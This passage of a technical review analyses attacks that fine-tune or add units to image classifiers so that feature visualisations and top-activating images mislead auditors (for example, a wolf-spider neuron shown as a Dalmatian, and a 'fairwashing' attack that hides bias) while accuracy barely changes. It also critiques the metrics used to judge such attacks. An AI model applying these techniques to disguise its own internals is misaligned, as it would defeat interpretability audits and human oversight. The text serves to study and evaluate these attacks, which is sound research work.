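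Both conditions matter to an auditor. If the sentence's condition holds, a developer can choose the picture while the unit keeps doing the same job. Under the formula's condition, an auditor who sees a harmless picture cannot infer what the unit does on other images. For example, $x$ and $x^{10}$ both peak at 1 for inputs between 0 and 1, but at 0.5 they give 0.5 and about 0.001. The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues concern this second problem.

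Requiring exactly equal activations is too strict for a fine-tuned network, where almost every activation changes slightly. A usable definition needs a minimum distance between the pictures, a maximum difference in behaviour, and a limit on the weight change. Geirhos and colleagues do not limit the weight change, so their definition does not distinguish editing one weight from adding a whole new circuit.

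### Comparing pictures

The simplest comparison goes pixel by pixel. If two images have pixel values $p_i$ and $q_i$ between 0 and 1, their mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - q_i)^2.$$

Mean squared error depends too much on position. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), shifting an image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, by one pixel flips every pixel and gives an error of 1, the largest possible, although a person sees no difference. A plain mid-grey square has an error of 0.25 from the same stripes.

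Pixel error can be misleading. Bareeva and colleagues visualised ten neurons of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and compared the pictures with the attack's target image, a photograph of a Dalmatian. Before any attack, the mean pixel error was between 0.12 and 0.14. They also compared pictures of the same neuron from networks where the attack had not targeted that neuron, and the error was between 0.14 and 0.20. By this measure, all ten neurons' pictures were closer to the Dalmatian than to another picture of the same neuron. Pixel error and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, are more useful when an attack reproduces the target almost exactly, as happened in a small network for handwritten digits.

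Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) measures the distance between two images' activations in a pretrained network, in this case AlexNet, rather than between their pixels. A lower value means the images are more similar. LPIPS tolerates small differences in texture but compares the images position by position, so moving an object across the picture can raise the distance.

CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, is less sensitive to layout. It turns an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. The similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them, $a \cdot b / (\|a\|\|b\|)$. For the ten neurons, CLIP similarity was 0.49 to 0.57 for the Dalmatian and 0.82 to 0.96 for other pictures of the same neuron, which is the order a person would expect.

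A CLIP score after an attack means little without the score before it. In the digit network, the visualisation already had a similarity of 0.88 to its target, a cross, before the attack. In the weapon detector, a successful attack raised the score from 0.60 to 0.88. The weapon detector is also built on one CLIP network, and Bareeva and colleagues score its visualisations with another, which could fail in the same ways.

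CLIP can also compare a picture with a description, such as "an image of a dalmatian". These scores fall in a narrow range. For a neuron that detects wolf spiders, an attack raised similarity to the target label from 0.23 to 0.31 and lowered similarity to the true label from 0.29 to 0.23. Using both labels helps to distinguish a picture that has been replaced from one that has only lost its original subject. However, the result depends on the wording of the label, and a picture can match the words without resembling the target photograph. After an attack on a "broccoli" neuron in a vision transformer, similarity to the target label (sea lions on rocks) rose from 0.23 to 0.29, but CLIP similarity to the target image fell from 0.51 to 0.50 and LPIPS rose from 0.73 to 0.74. A paper that gave only the label score could have reported this attack as a success, although it failed by both image scores.

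Visualisations start from a random point, so results vary between runs and the measurement has to be repeated. Bareeva and colleagues generated 100 pictures for most networks and 30 for the weapon detector, and they report means and standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.02, a difference of 0.01 between two single pictures could be due to the random start alone. A small standard deviation does not show that the pictures are faithful, however, because a successful attack can produce the same false picture every time.

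An average can hide occasional failures of the attack. Suppose 90 runs out of 100 give a similarity of 0.69 and the other ten give the original 0.53. The mean is still 0.67, but an auditor who makes ten pictures has about a 65 per cent chance of seeing the original at least once. Reporting the share of runs that show the target, as well as the mean, would help.

To measure change across a whole layer, *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* computes the CLIP similarity between every pair of visualisations in the layer, both before and after the attack. A rise in similarity means that the units' pictures have become more alike. This suits an attack that gives every unit the same picture, but it would not detect one that made all the units exchange pictures, because the set of pairwise similarities would stay the same even though every picture would be wrong.

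### Tests with people

All these scores are proxies for human judgement. *VITAL* (2025), which introduces a new visualisation method, asked 58 participants directly. They rated how well a picture matched a given word and how well a hidden neuron's picture matched its top-activating images, and they described pictures in their own words. The comparison with top-activating images is the most relevant to manipulation, because a false picture should match those images poorly if they have stayed the same. Still, a participant can find a picture clear without being able to predict what the neuron will do.

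*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested how well people can predict a unit's response, using 174 participants and a method that Zimmermann and colleagues introduced in 2021. Participants saw visualisations of a unit, then two copies of one photograph, each with a different part hidden by a square, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. A control group saw no visualisations. Both the visualisation method and the network significantly affected how likely participants were to answer correctly. This kind of test addresses the formula's condition because it measures what a person can infer about behaviour from a picture.

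In a related test, participants see a unit's most and least activating images and choose which of two new images belongs with the most activating ones. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) argues that people can often pass this test by grouping images by subject, without being able to say what the unit detects. Its control experiment replaces the highly activating images with ones that carry little or no information about the unit. If the test measured only understanding of the unit, participants should then be right 50 per cent of the time. Any human study of manipulated pictures would benefit from the same control, because participants might answer correctly for reasons unrelated to the pictures. Bareeva and colleagues did not run a study with human participants.

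### Comparing top-activating images

For dataset images, one can compare either the whole ranking or only the top of it. Kendall's $\tau$ compares the whole ranking. For every pair of images, check whether the attack reversed their order. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ pairs reversed and $n$ images,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

The value is 1 for an unchanged ranking and $-1$ for a complete reversal. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2024), Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues compute this value for each channel on a large subset of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and then average it over the channels of a layer.

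The top images have very little influence on $\tau$. If the top ten images in a ranking of 1,000 move to the bottom, only 9,900 of the 499,500 pairs are reversed, and $\tau$ is still 0.96. If the top ten instead stay in place and the other 990 reverse their order, $\tau$ falls to about $-0.96$. A high $\tau$ therefore reflects the unit's general behaviour more than the images an auditor would look at.

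The papers use $\tau$ somewhat inconsistently. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* marks lower values of $\tau$ as better for the attack in its results table, but its text treats a high value as a sign that ProxPulse changed the channel's behaviour only slightly. The second reading is more useful for a manipulation attack, which is supposed to preserve behaviour.

The CLIP-$\delta$ score measures whether the subject of the top images has changed. For channel $j$, let $s_{\text{old}}$ be the average CLIP similarity among its original top images, $s_{\text{new}}$ the average similarity between the original and new ones, and $s_{\text{other}}$ the average similarity between its original top images and those of the other channels. Then

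$$\delta_j = \frac{s_{\text{old}} - s_{\text{new}}}{s_{\text{other}}}.$$

With values of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.50, the score is 0.30. If ten photographs of peacocks replace ten other photographs of peacocks, the score stays near zero, as it should if the aim is to detect a change of subject. The highest realistic score depends on the channel, which is a weakness. If the new images are no more similar to the old ones than other channels' images are, then $\delta_j = s_{\text{old}}/s_{\text{other}} - 1$. With $s_{\text{other}} = 0.50$, $\delta_j$ is 0.5 for a channel whose original images were very alike ($s_{\text{old}} = 0.75$), but only 0.1 for a channel with mixed images ($s_{\text{old}} = 0.55$). An average over channels therefore combines scores with different realistic maximums.

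Nanfack and colleagues also check for what they call the whack-a-mole problem, in which the original behaviour moves to another channel. They compare each channel's original ranking and top images with those of every other channel after the attack. For the images, they divide the highest similarity by the highest similarity to another channel before the attack, so that channels that were already near-duplicates do not cause false positives. A value of about 1 or less suggests that the behaviour has not moved. They acknowledge that the check may be imperfect, since confirming it would require looking at every channel.

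Jaccard overlap, a simpler measure, is the number of images that appear on both lists divided by the number that appear on at least one. If two top-100 lists share $s$ images, it equals $s/(200 - s)$, so an overlap of 0.56 means about 72 shared images and 0.84 means about 91. The measure ignores the order of the images and what they show. At an overlap of 0.56, the roughly 28 images that dropped out of the first list could have been replaced by similar images or very different ones without changing the score.

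### Checking that behaviour stayed the same

Accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly, is the most common check and the weakest for a single unit. When Nanfack and colleagues switched off one channel of AlexNet, accuracy fell by only 0.2 per cent, so an attack could destroy a hidden unit's function without noticeably lowering accuracy. Output units are also hard to check this way, because each ImageNet class makes up only 0.1 per cent of the standard test images. A network that misclassified every wolf spider would lose at most 0.1 percentage points of accuracy from those images. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* therefore also examines accuracy class by class, which helps with output units but much less with hidden ones.

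Bareeva and colleagues make the same objection to ProxPulse, which is designed to preserve the network's outputs but not its internal activations. If the unit no longer detects what it used to, a new picture might correctly show what it detects now.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the unit itself separates its class from others. It equals the probability that a random image of the unit's class activates the unit more than a random image of any other class, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The measure requires a known class, which output neurons have and most hidden units do not.

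AUROC depends only on the order of activations across the two groups. Suppose a unit's activations are 9 and 8 on two spider images and 2 and 1 on two other images. After an attack, they are 3 and 2.5 on the spider images and 2.4 and 0.5 on the others. AUROC is 1 before and after the attack, although the gap between the groups has shrunk from 6 to 0.1. In one experiment by Bareeva and colleagues, the wolf spider neuron kept an AUROC of 1.00 while the network's accuracy fell from 76.13 to 66.58 per cent.

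Rounding adds to the problem. The ImageNet test set used here has 50 wolf spiders and 49,950 other images. A printed AUROC of 1.00 could be as low as 0.995, and then about 250 other images would rank above each spider on average. The top-ranked images can therefore change considerably while the printed value stays at 1.00. After one attack with an AUROC of 1.00, the most activating test image was a Dalmatian.

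Activation error gives a more direct answer. If $a(\theta, x_i)$ and $a(\theta', x_i)$ are the unit's activations on natural image $i$ before and after the weight change, the error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a(\theta', x_i) - a(\theta, x_i)\big)^2.$$

It is best to divide this error by the variance of the original activations, because an error of 0.04 is negligible if the variance is 25 and serious if the variance is 0.05. The largest change on any image is also worth reporting, because a few extreme cases may barely affect the average, and the margin rule for top-activating images requires a limit on the change for every image. The test should use images that the attacker did not use for fine-tuning. Gradient Slingshots is designed to keep the error small on training images, but Bareeva and colleagues do not report how large it was on test images.

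For visual circuits, *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* uses the Pearson correlation between the activations of the circuit and those of the full network. Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling every activation leaves it at 1. The paper also applies Kendall's $\tau$ to the ranking of the filters by their estimated contribution to the unit. The last measure divides each new picture's similarity to the closest original picture in its layer by its similarity to the original picture of the same channel. By this definition, the ratio cannot be below 1, because the closest picture is at least as similar as any other. Most of the reported values are below 1, so the authors may have plotted the inverse.

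### The size of the weight change

The usual measure of size is the Euclidean norm of the change,

$$\|\theta' - \theta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (\theta_i' - \theta_i)^2},$$

preferably divided by the norm of the original weights. On its own it does not distinguish a concentrated change from a diffuse one. Changing a single weight by 1 and changing a million weights by 0.001 each both give a norm of 1. One should therefore also report how many weights changed, and by how much at most. After fine-tuning, the count alone is not very informative, since nearly all the trainable weights may have moved a little. The rescaling of ReLU units described earlier can also make the norm large without any change in function.

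The attack papers measure pictures and behaviour in many ways but give almost no information about the size of the change.

| Work | Synthetic pictures | Top-activating images | Behaviour | Size of weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geirhos and colleagues | Examples side by side | None | Accuracy | Existing weights unchanged, new units added |
| Nanfack and colleagues | Examples side by side | Kendall's τ, CLIP-δ | Accuracy, Kendall's τ | None in the main text |
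| *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* | CLIP similarity within a layer | Kendall's τ, CLIP-δ | Accuracy, also by class | None in the main text |
| Bareeva and colleagues | CLIP, LPIPS, pixel error, SSIM | Jaccard overlap | Accuracy, AUROC | None |

*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* calls the modification made by ProxPulse minor because the original visualisation returns when one removes most of the weights that contribute little to the unit. This is evidence about where in the network the change acts, but it doesn't tell us how large the change is.

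Even a reported norm would need a control for comparison. The natural one is a random weight change of the same norm, drawn many times and matched layer by layer because layers differ in scale. For example, if a linear unit has 10,000 weights and a weight vector of length 1, a random change of length 0.5 is almost perpendicular to that vector. It therefore turns the maximiser by about 27 degrees, as far as a deliberate perpendicular change of the same length would. On a natural input of length 1, it typically changes the activation by only about $0.5/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.005$. So a random change can alter the picture considerably and still preserve behaviour. It is very unlikely to move the picture much towards a chosen target, because its component in the target's direction is also only about 0.005, whereas a deliberate change could have a component of 0.5 in that direction.

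An experiment on manipulation should therefore measure both the picture's distance from the original and its similarity to the target, and compare each with the result of a random weight change of equal norm. If the random change alters the picture as much as the attack does, the picture is fragile in general, and only the similarity to the target is due to the attack. In a deep network, the random change might also ruin accuracy. A second random control, scaled to cause the same loss of accuracy as the attack, would then be more informative.

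None of the four papers reports, in its main text, a control that changes the weights in a random direction by as much as the attack does. The closest is a baseline in which Nanfack and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet without the attack. Kendall's $\tau$ stayed at 0.969 and CLIP-$\delta$ at 0.001, so fine-tuning alone did not replace the top-activating images. But the weights may have changed much less than under the attack, and the baseline does not show what an equally large random change would have done.

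## Experiments that changed the synthetic visualisation

Geirhos and colleagues were the first to replace the visualisations of a working image classifier. They added units that could display any picture and barely reduced accuracy. Bareeva and colleagues later replaced visualisations by fine-tuning alone, which usually lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. In large networks, the new picture only partly resembled the target image.

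### Added units

Geirhos and colleagues first altered Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet. They attached a few extra units to each unit in its last layer. One of these extra units detects whether the input is a photograph or a visualisation in progress. The output follows the original unit when the input is a photograph and a different unit during a visualisation.

Every unit in the last layer then showed the picture belonging to the unit 100 places away in the list of classes. In a variant of the attack, units showed images the researchers had chosen freely, such as the Mona Lisa, with some distortion from the visualisation program's random transformations. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's highest-scoring class, fell from 69.146 to 68.744 per cent, a net loss of about 200 correct answers on the 50,000 ImageNet test images. Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct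 if the right class is among the five highest-scoring, fell from 88.858 to 88.330 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues attribute these losses to occasional mistakes by the detector.

They also compared the two networks' predictions image by image, which is a stricter test than comparing accuracy because new correct answers cannot offset new errors. The networks agreed on 9,952 of 10,000 images in ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the ImageNet classes, and on 5,797 of 5,878 in NINCO, a set of photographs of things outside those classes.

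The second attack used ResNet-50 and a randomly chosen intermediate layer. It added units that are inactive on photographs and respond only when activations exceed the level that photographs produce. All 512 units of the layer then had near-identical visualisations. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy did not change, and every prediction on ImageNet-V2 and NINCO stayed the same. The attack also worked on an earlier layer and on two layers at once.

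These experiments are the clearest cases of the picture changing while the network's behaviour stayed the same. A weakness of the deception is that the original units are still in the network, so anyone who visualises them directly gets the original pictures. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this for the attack on Inception-V1.

### How visualisations differ from photographs

Both attacks are possible because an optimised image differs from a photograph in ways that a network can detect. The attack on Inception-V1 uses a detector that distinguishes the two by appearance. It correctly classified 99.66 per cent of photographs and 99.31 per cent of synthetic images, although the synthetic test images came from different units than its training images. The synthetic test images included unfinished ones from many stages of the optimisation, so the detector can recognise a visualisation long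 before it is complete. Switching off all the random transformations made the visualisations look substantially different, but the detector was just as accurate.

The attack on ResNet-50 relies on the fact that a visualisation usually activates a unit far more than any photograph does, because the optimisation can combine everything the unit responds to in one image. Suppose that no photograph raises a unit's activation above 10 and that optimisation raises it to 40. An added unit that responds only above 10 then has no effect on any photograph, but it can steer the optimisation once the activation passes 10. Starting the optimisation from a photograph instead of noise did not help in the experiment. The pictures still came out near-identical, presumably because the optimisation soon leaves the range of natural activations either way.

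This gap in activation is smaller in some networks. Geirhos and colleagues repeated both tests on a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial examples. They had a theoretical reason to expect more reliable visualisations there, because the outputs of such networks tend to change less sharply with the input. For some of its units, certain photographs produced slightly higher activations than the visualisation did. The researchers therefore had to let the added units respond to a few photographs, which lowered accuracy from 63.924 to 63.784 per cent, or by about 70 test images. The visualisations again became nearly identical. The detector built for Inception-V1 was still 99.19 per cent accurate on this network's visualisations without retraining. Adversarial training of this strength made the attack reduce accuracy slightly more but did not prevent it.

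### Fine-tuning without added units

Bareeva and colleagues presented Gradient Slingshots at a workshop in 2024, and the full paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025. The attack fine-tunes the existing weights so that a unit's activation rises towards the target image throughout the region the search is likely to cross. It also keeps activations on natural images close to their original values.

Bareeva and colleagues use a small example to show that the two aims need not conflict. A network classifies points in a plane, and all the data lie within 5 units of the centre. The attack reshapes the activation in a region more than three times as far from the centre, and the activations on the data stay largely the same. They also prove that gradient ascent will reach the target if the activation has exactly the intended shape and the search uses no regularisation. Neither condition holds for a standard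 visualisation of a large network, because fine-tuning only approximates the shape and the visualisation program transforms the image at random. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how well the attack works on large networks.

The main experiment aimed to make the visualisation of ResNet-50's "wolf spider" neuron resemble a target photograph of a Dalmatian holding a green tennis ball. Accuracy fell from 76.13 to 75.13 per cent, a net loss of about 500 correctly classified test images, while the neuron's AUROC stayed at 1.00. Over 100 visualisations, mean CLIP similarity to the target rose from 0.53 to 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and LPIPS distance fell from 0.69 to 0.59. The new visualisations contain a Dalmatian's eyes and spotted fur and the green of the ball, but not the arrangement of the photograph. Two visualisations of the same unattacked neuron usually have a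 CLIP similarity above 0.8, so 0.69 indicates that the new ones share the target's subject without copying it, which is enough to hide the spider.

To show that they had not picked an easy neuron, Bareeva and colleagues attacked the first ten output neurons of ResNet-50 one at a time, with the same target. CLIP similarity to the Dalmatian rose from at most 0.57 to between 0.65 and 0.72, and LPIPS fell to about 0.60 in every case. Accuracy was, for example, 75.15 per cent after the attack on the "goldfish" neuron and 75.56 per cent after the one on "rooster". The attack therefore works on more than one neuron, but all ten were output neurons. Hidden units, which an auditor would have more reason to visualise, could be easier or harder to manipulate.

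The likeness to the target varied a great deal between networks:

| Network and training images | Original subject → target | Accuracy (%) | CLIP similarity to target | LPIPS distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | zero → cross | 99.67 → 98.98 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.15 → 0.11 |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | cat → the word "FAKE" | 86.33 → 85.15 | 0.74 → 0.78 | 0.25 → 0.16 |
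| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | gondola → combine harvester | 71.89 → 71.40 | 0.64 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.34 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | wolf spider → Dalmatian | 76.13 → 75.13 | 0.53 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.59 |
| ViT-L/32 (a vision transformer), ImageNet | broccoli → sea lions | 76.97 → 76.06 | 0.51 → 0.50 | 0.73 → 0.74 |

CIFAR-10 contains photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. TinyImageNet photographs are 64 by 64 pixels, and the ImageNet networks use 224 by 224. In the digit network, the cross is almost an exact copy of the target image, and the pixel error fell from 0.13 to 0.03. Bareeva and colleagues also describe the VGG-9 result as near-perfect, but its SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, rose only from 0.03 to 0.33.

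They attribute the weaker likeness on ImageNet to how a network can store the target. In a small network, the filters are large compared with the image and can hold the target's pattern directly. In a network for larger images, each filter covers only a tiny part of the picture and the pooling layers discard much of the information about position, so the attack has to build the target from features the network already has. ResNet-50 has features for spots, eyes and green patches, but a convolutional network responds similarly to different arrangements of them. In the vision transformer, the layout survived better than the details, and the visualisation showed a rocky scene with shapes like sea lions against blue. The attack hid the broccoli better than it reproduced the target.

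Bareeva and colleagues also hid the rifle feature of the weapon detector described earlier. The feature's visualisation then showed a penguin, while the detector remained almost as accurate as before.

### The trade-off between picture and accuracy

An attacker must decide how much weight to give to preserving the network and how much to changing the picture. Bareeva and colleagues varied this balance for the wolf spider neuron and left everything else the same. These are some of their results, ordered from the strongest emphasis on preservation to the weakest:

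| Emphasis on preservation | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | CLIP similarity to target | LPIPS distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.13 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Strongest | 76.07 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Used in the main experiment | 75.13 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Weaker | 71.52 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Weaker still | 52.09 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Very weak | 30.19 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
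| Weakest | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.78 |

The attack predictably fails when preservation dominates. Less obviously, it also fails when preservation is weakest. Accuracy is then close to the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing, yet the picture looks no more like a Dalmatian than before the attack. Bareeva and colleagues suggest that drastic changes may create new peaks far from the target, where the search gets stuck. Such changes may also destroy the detectors for fur and eyes that the network needs to assemble the Dalmatian.

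The digit network supports the second reason. After its accuracy fell from 99.67 to 19.39 per cent, its visualisation still closely matched the cross, with a CLIP similarity of 0.95 and a pixel error of 0.02. A network that can store the target directly doesn't need its old features to reproduce it. If this is right, preserving a large network's behaviour is partly in the attacker's interest, and a good false picture won't necessarily come with visible damage.

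The visualisation in ResNet-50 also changed abruptly. With slightly more emphasis on preservation than in the main experiment, accuracy was 75.77 per cent and CLIP similarity was still 0.53. The next setting gave 75.13 per cent and 0.69. The attack therefore went from having no measurable effect on the CLIP score to succeeding with a further loss of only 0.64 percentage points of accuracy. This looks more like the search switching to a different peak than one peak drifting gradually, though the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

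Success does not depend smoothly on the balance either. At one setting the digit network kept 98.10 per cent accuracy, but its picture was no closer to the cross than the original by CLIP similarity (0.86 against 0.88). At the next, with 96.34 per cent accuracy, the mean SSIM was 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.29, so some visualisations probably showed the cross clearly and others did not. An attacker therefore has to try several settings, and Bareeva and colleagues list the effort of this search among the limitations of their method. A single attempt takes only about three hours on one graphics processor for ResNet-50 and about a minute for the vision transformer.

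### Network size

To study the effect of network size, Bareeva and colleagues trained 16 VGG networks on CIFAR-10, with four depths from 11 to 19 layers and four widths. In each network, they tried to replace the visualisation of the "cat" neuron with a photograph of a goldfish.

The narrowest and shallowest network lost 50.84 points of accuracy, and its pictures had a mean LPIPS distance of 0.17 from the goldfish. The four widest networks lost between 2.23 and 4.93 points, with distances of 0.02 to 0.04. Larger networks therefore gave better false pictures and lost less accuracy. The attack also changed the pictures in the small networks, but anyone who tested those classifiers would have noticed the drop in accuracy.

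Width had a larger effect than depth over the ranges tested. In the narrowest 11-layer network, the loss was 50.84 points. Making every layer eight times as wide reduced it to 4.93, while increasing the depth to 19 layers reduced it only to 30.47. But the comparison is uneven, because eight times the width means about 64 times as many weights in most layers, and the extra depth adds far fewer. More depth did not always improve the likeness: among the narrowest networks, the deepest had a distance of 0.14, compared with 0.08 for the second deepest. Bareeva and colleagues suspect that gradients in very deep networks are too irregular for fine-tuning to work well.

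Individual entries should not be given too much weight. One network lost 37.62 points although a shallower one of the same width lost only 23.20, which suggests that chance affects the outcome of fine-tuning. The paper's standard deviations do not measure this variation, because they come from 100 visualisations of each altered network, not from repeated attacks. The overall trend is too large for chance to explain. But all 16 networks handled tiny images, and for large images the likeness was weaker even though the networks were bigger. The outcome seems to depend on a network's capacity relative to the picture it must store.

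### The target image

According to the paper's abstract, the attack can replace a visualisation with arbitrary targets, but the experiments support this only for networks with plenty of spare capacity. In the digit network and VGG-9, the targets were a drawn cross and a printed word, neither of which is in the training data. In ResNet-18, where the attacked neuron was "gondola", the choice of target made a clear difference.

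Bareeva and colleagues tried a plain grey image, a pink one, a sketch of a dog and a range of photographs as targets, without adjusting the other settings. Photographs worked better than the plain images and the sketch. Those from the network's training set worked no better than others, so the network does not need to have seen the target. The best result came from a photograph of a bird on water, whose outline resembles a gondola. They infer that the attack works best when the target contains things that the neuron already responds to.

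This limits an attacker somewhat, because a target that looks too much like the original subject would hide little. But an image of a bird would still mislead someone checking whether a neuron detects boats. Choosing settings separately for each target might also narrow the differences between targets, so the experiment shows which targets are easy more reliably than which are impossible.

### Effects on other units

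If an attack on one neuron also changed the pictures of many others, an auditor might notice. Bareeva and colleagues therefore visualised ten other output neurons of the ResNet-50 whose wolf spider neuron had been manipulated, and conclude that the attack left these pictures virtually unaffected.

For nine of the ten neurons, the visualisation's CLIP similarity to a reference picture of the same neuron changed by at most 0.03 between the original network and the altered one. For the "hammerhead" neuron, it fell from 0.95 to 0.82, and the standard deviation rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The larger standard deviation suggests that the neuron's visualisation had become unstable. The numbers would fit a third of the runs still having a similarity of 0.95 and the rest about 0.76, though they would fit other patterns as well. Pixel error barely changed, from 0.17 to 0.16, but it is a poor measure for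 such pictures.

The ten neurons are the first ten in the list of classes, seven kinds of fish and three birds. One would expect an attack on "wolf spider" with a Dalmatian as the target to disturb spider and dog neurons most, but none of the ten detects either animal. Even if the ten had been a random sample, one altered neuron out of ten would be compatible with a true share from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Most of the pictures checked in the experiment survived, but this gives little idea of how many of the other 989 output neurons changed, and the experiment did not cover hidden units.

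### Other attacks and newer kinds of feature

Both groups have published their code, so others can check the results. The nearest thing to independent confirmation is ProxPulse, a different group's fine-tuning attack described in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*. It alters top-activating images as well as visualisations. ProxPulse confirms that fine-tuning can change these images, but it is a different method, so it doesn't confirm the particular numbers for Gradient Slingshots.

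Bareeva and colleagues imagine an audit that uses features from a sparse autoencoder, but in the weapon detector they attacked a direction computed from the average difference between activations on rifle photographs and on other images. An auditor who trained an autoencoder on the altered network might get a slightly different direction. The search would then follow a mixture of the manipulated direction and others, and the experiment does not show which would determine the resulting image.

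*SALVE* uses autoencoder features to edit the last-layer weights of an image classifier, strengthening or weakening a feature's influence on a class. The network computes these features before the last layer, so the edits cannot alter their visualisations. A feature's role in the classification can therefore change while its visualisation stays the same, which is the reverse of what the attacks do.

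*ADAPT* (2026) extends feature visualisation to autoencoder features in language models by searching for the text that activates a feature most. It does not test a manipulation attack. The results for images may not carry over to text, because text consists of separate symbols, so a search cannot move through it in the small continuous steps that Gradient Slingshots redirects.

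## Experiments that changed the top-activating images and the circuits

Nanfack and colleagues replaced the top-activating images across whole layers of AlexNet, and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. An auditor who distrusts synthetic visualisations can look at these images instead. They are real photographs found by running a dataset through the network, so there is no gradient ascent for an attacker to redirect. By the margin rule, an attacker must change a unit's activation on at least some photographs to replace its top images, but can do so if only the network's accuracy needs to be preserved.

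### Why the outputs can survive

A hidden unit affects the classification only through the layers after it, and fine-tuning can adjust those layers too. As an illustration, suppose that a hidden neuron has an activation $a$ between 0 and 10 on every photograph, and that the next layer multiplies it by 2. Now replace $a$ with $10 - a$, change the next layer's weight to $-2$ and add a constant of 20:

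$$-2(10 - a) + 20 = 2a.$$

The next layer receives the same input as before, so no class score changes. But the ranking of the photographs by the neuron's activation is now reversed (Kendall's $\tau$ is $-1$), so the new top images are the ones that used to activate the neuron least.

Fine-tuning a large network only approximates such an exchange. But large networks have redundant channels, and the top images are a tiny part of the data. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels, so the top ten images for each channel together make up at most 2,560 of about 1.28 million training images, or 0.2 per cent.

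### Replacing the images of a whole layer

Nanfack and colleagues tested three types of attack. The push-down attack replaces a channel's current top images with any others. The push-up attack makes photographs chosen by the attacker the top images. The fairwashing attack makes the top images look less biased while the network's classifications stay biased. All three fine-tune the network while keeping its predictions close to the original ones, but they are not designed to preserve hidden activations.

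A push-down attack on a single AlexNet channel replaced all the top images shown with photographs of other subjects, and accuracy fell by 0.04 percentage points. Nanfack and colleagues (2023, first version) report a Kendall's $\tau$ of $-0.030$ for this channel, so its rankings before and after the attack were almost unrelated. The attack therefore destroyed the channel's function more than it disguised it. Because a classifier can lose one channel with little effect on its accuracy, they went on to attack every channel of a layer at once, where switching them all off would ruin the classifier.

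| Network and layer | Attack | CLIP-δ | Kendall's τ | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, conv5 | None (fine-tuning only) | 0.001 | 0.969 | 56.5 |
| AlexNet, conv5 | Push-down | 0.249 | 0.530 | 56.2 |
| AlexNet, conv4 | Push-down | 0.205 | 0.548 | 56.2 |
| AlexNet, conv3 | Push-down | 0.127 | 0.573 | 56.1 |
| AlexNet, conv2 | Push-down | 0.056 | 0.612 | 56.3 |
| AlexNet, conv1 | Push-down | 0.043 | 0.682 | 56.1 |
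| AlexNet, conv5 | Push-up (goldfish) | 0.150 | 0.654 | 56.3 |
| EfficientNet, layer 7 | Push-down | 0.262 | 0.503 | 77.5 |

Each score is an average over a layer's channels, and conv1 to conv5 are AlexNet's convolutional layers in order. Nanfack and colleagues report similar findings for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

Individual channels changed to very different degrees. In conv5, the top images for channel 9 changed from terriers to barrels, with a $\tau$ of 0.072. Those for channel 2 changed from mosques, a teapot and a cocktail shaker to binoculars, a tripod and a beer bottle, but its $\tau$ was 0.575. Nanfack and colleagues infer from this higher value that probably only a subset of images, including the original top ones, changed rank. If so, the subset was large, because a $\tau$ of 0.575 means that about 21 per cent of all pairs of images swapped order. If demotion alone caused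 those swaps, the top 12 per cent of the ranking would have had to drop to the bottom.

The top images from the validation set, which the attack had not used, shifted to new subjects in the same way, so the network had not just memorised which training images to suppress.

Early layers were harder to change than late ones. Nanfack and colleagues suggest that this is because an early layer has few or no weights before it for fine-tuning to adjust, and because its filters must together extract the edges and colours that all later layers depend on. Part of the trend may come from CLIP-$\delta$, which tends to stay low for channels whose top images were mixed before fine-tuning, as those of edge detectors probably were. Kendall's $\tau$ doesn't have this weakness, and it shows the same trend, though less strongly.

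The whack-a-mole check gave little sign that the channels had merely swapped roles. After the push-down attack on conv5, the check's average ratio for images was 0.963. In the example chosen as the hardest, the old images of channel 193 resembled the new images of channel 163, but the original network already contained a near-duplicate of channel 193.

### Goldfish at the top

The push-up attack is more ambitious because the attacker chooses the new images. Nanfack and colleagues chose images of goldfish, and after the attack the top ten images for many conv5 channels included a few goldfish or were all goldfish. Photographs that share some traits with goldfish also rose in the rankings, so the channels had become sensitive to something more general than the images used in the attack.

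The change was more visible than the average scores suggest. Before the attack, the six top images shown for channel 170 were four peacocks, a bell pepper and a tree frog. Afterwards they were five goldfish and a peacock. A person looking at these images would probably interpret the channel differently, but its CLIP-$\delta$ was only 0.070.

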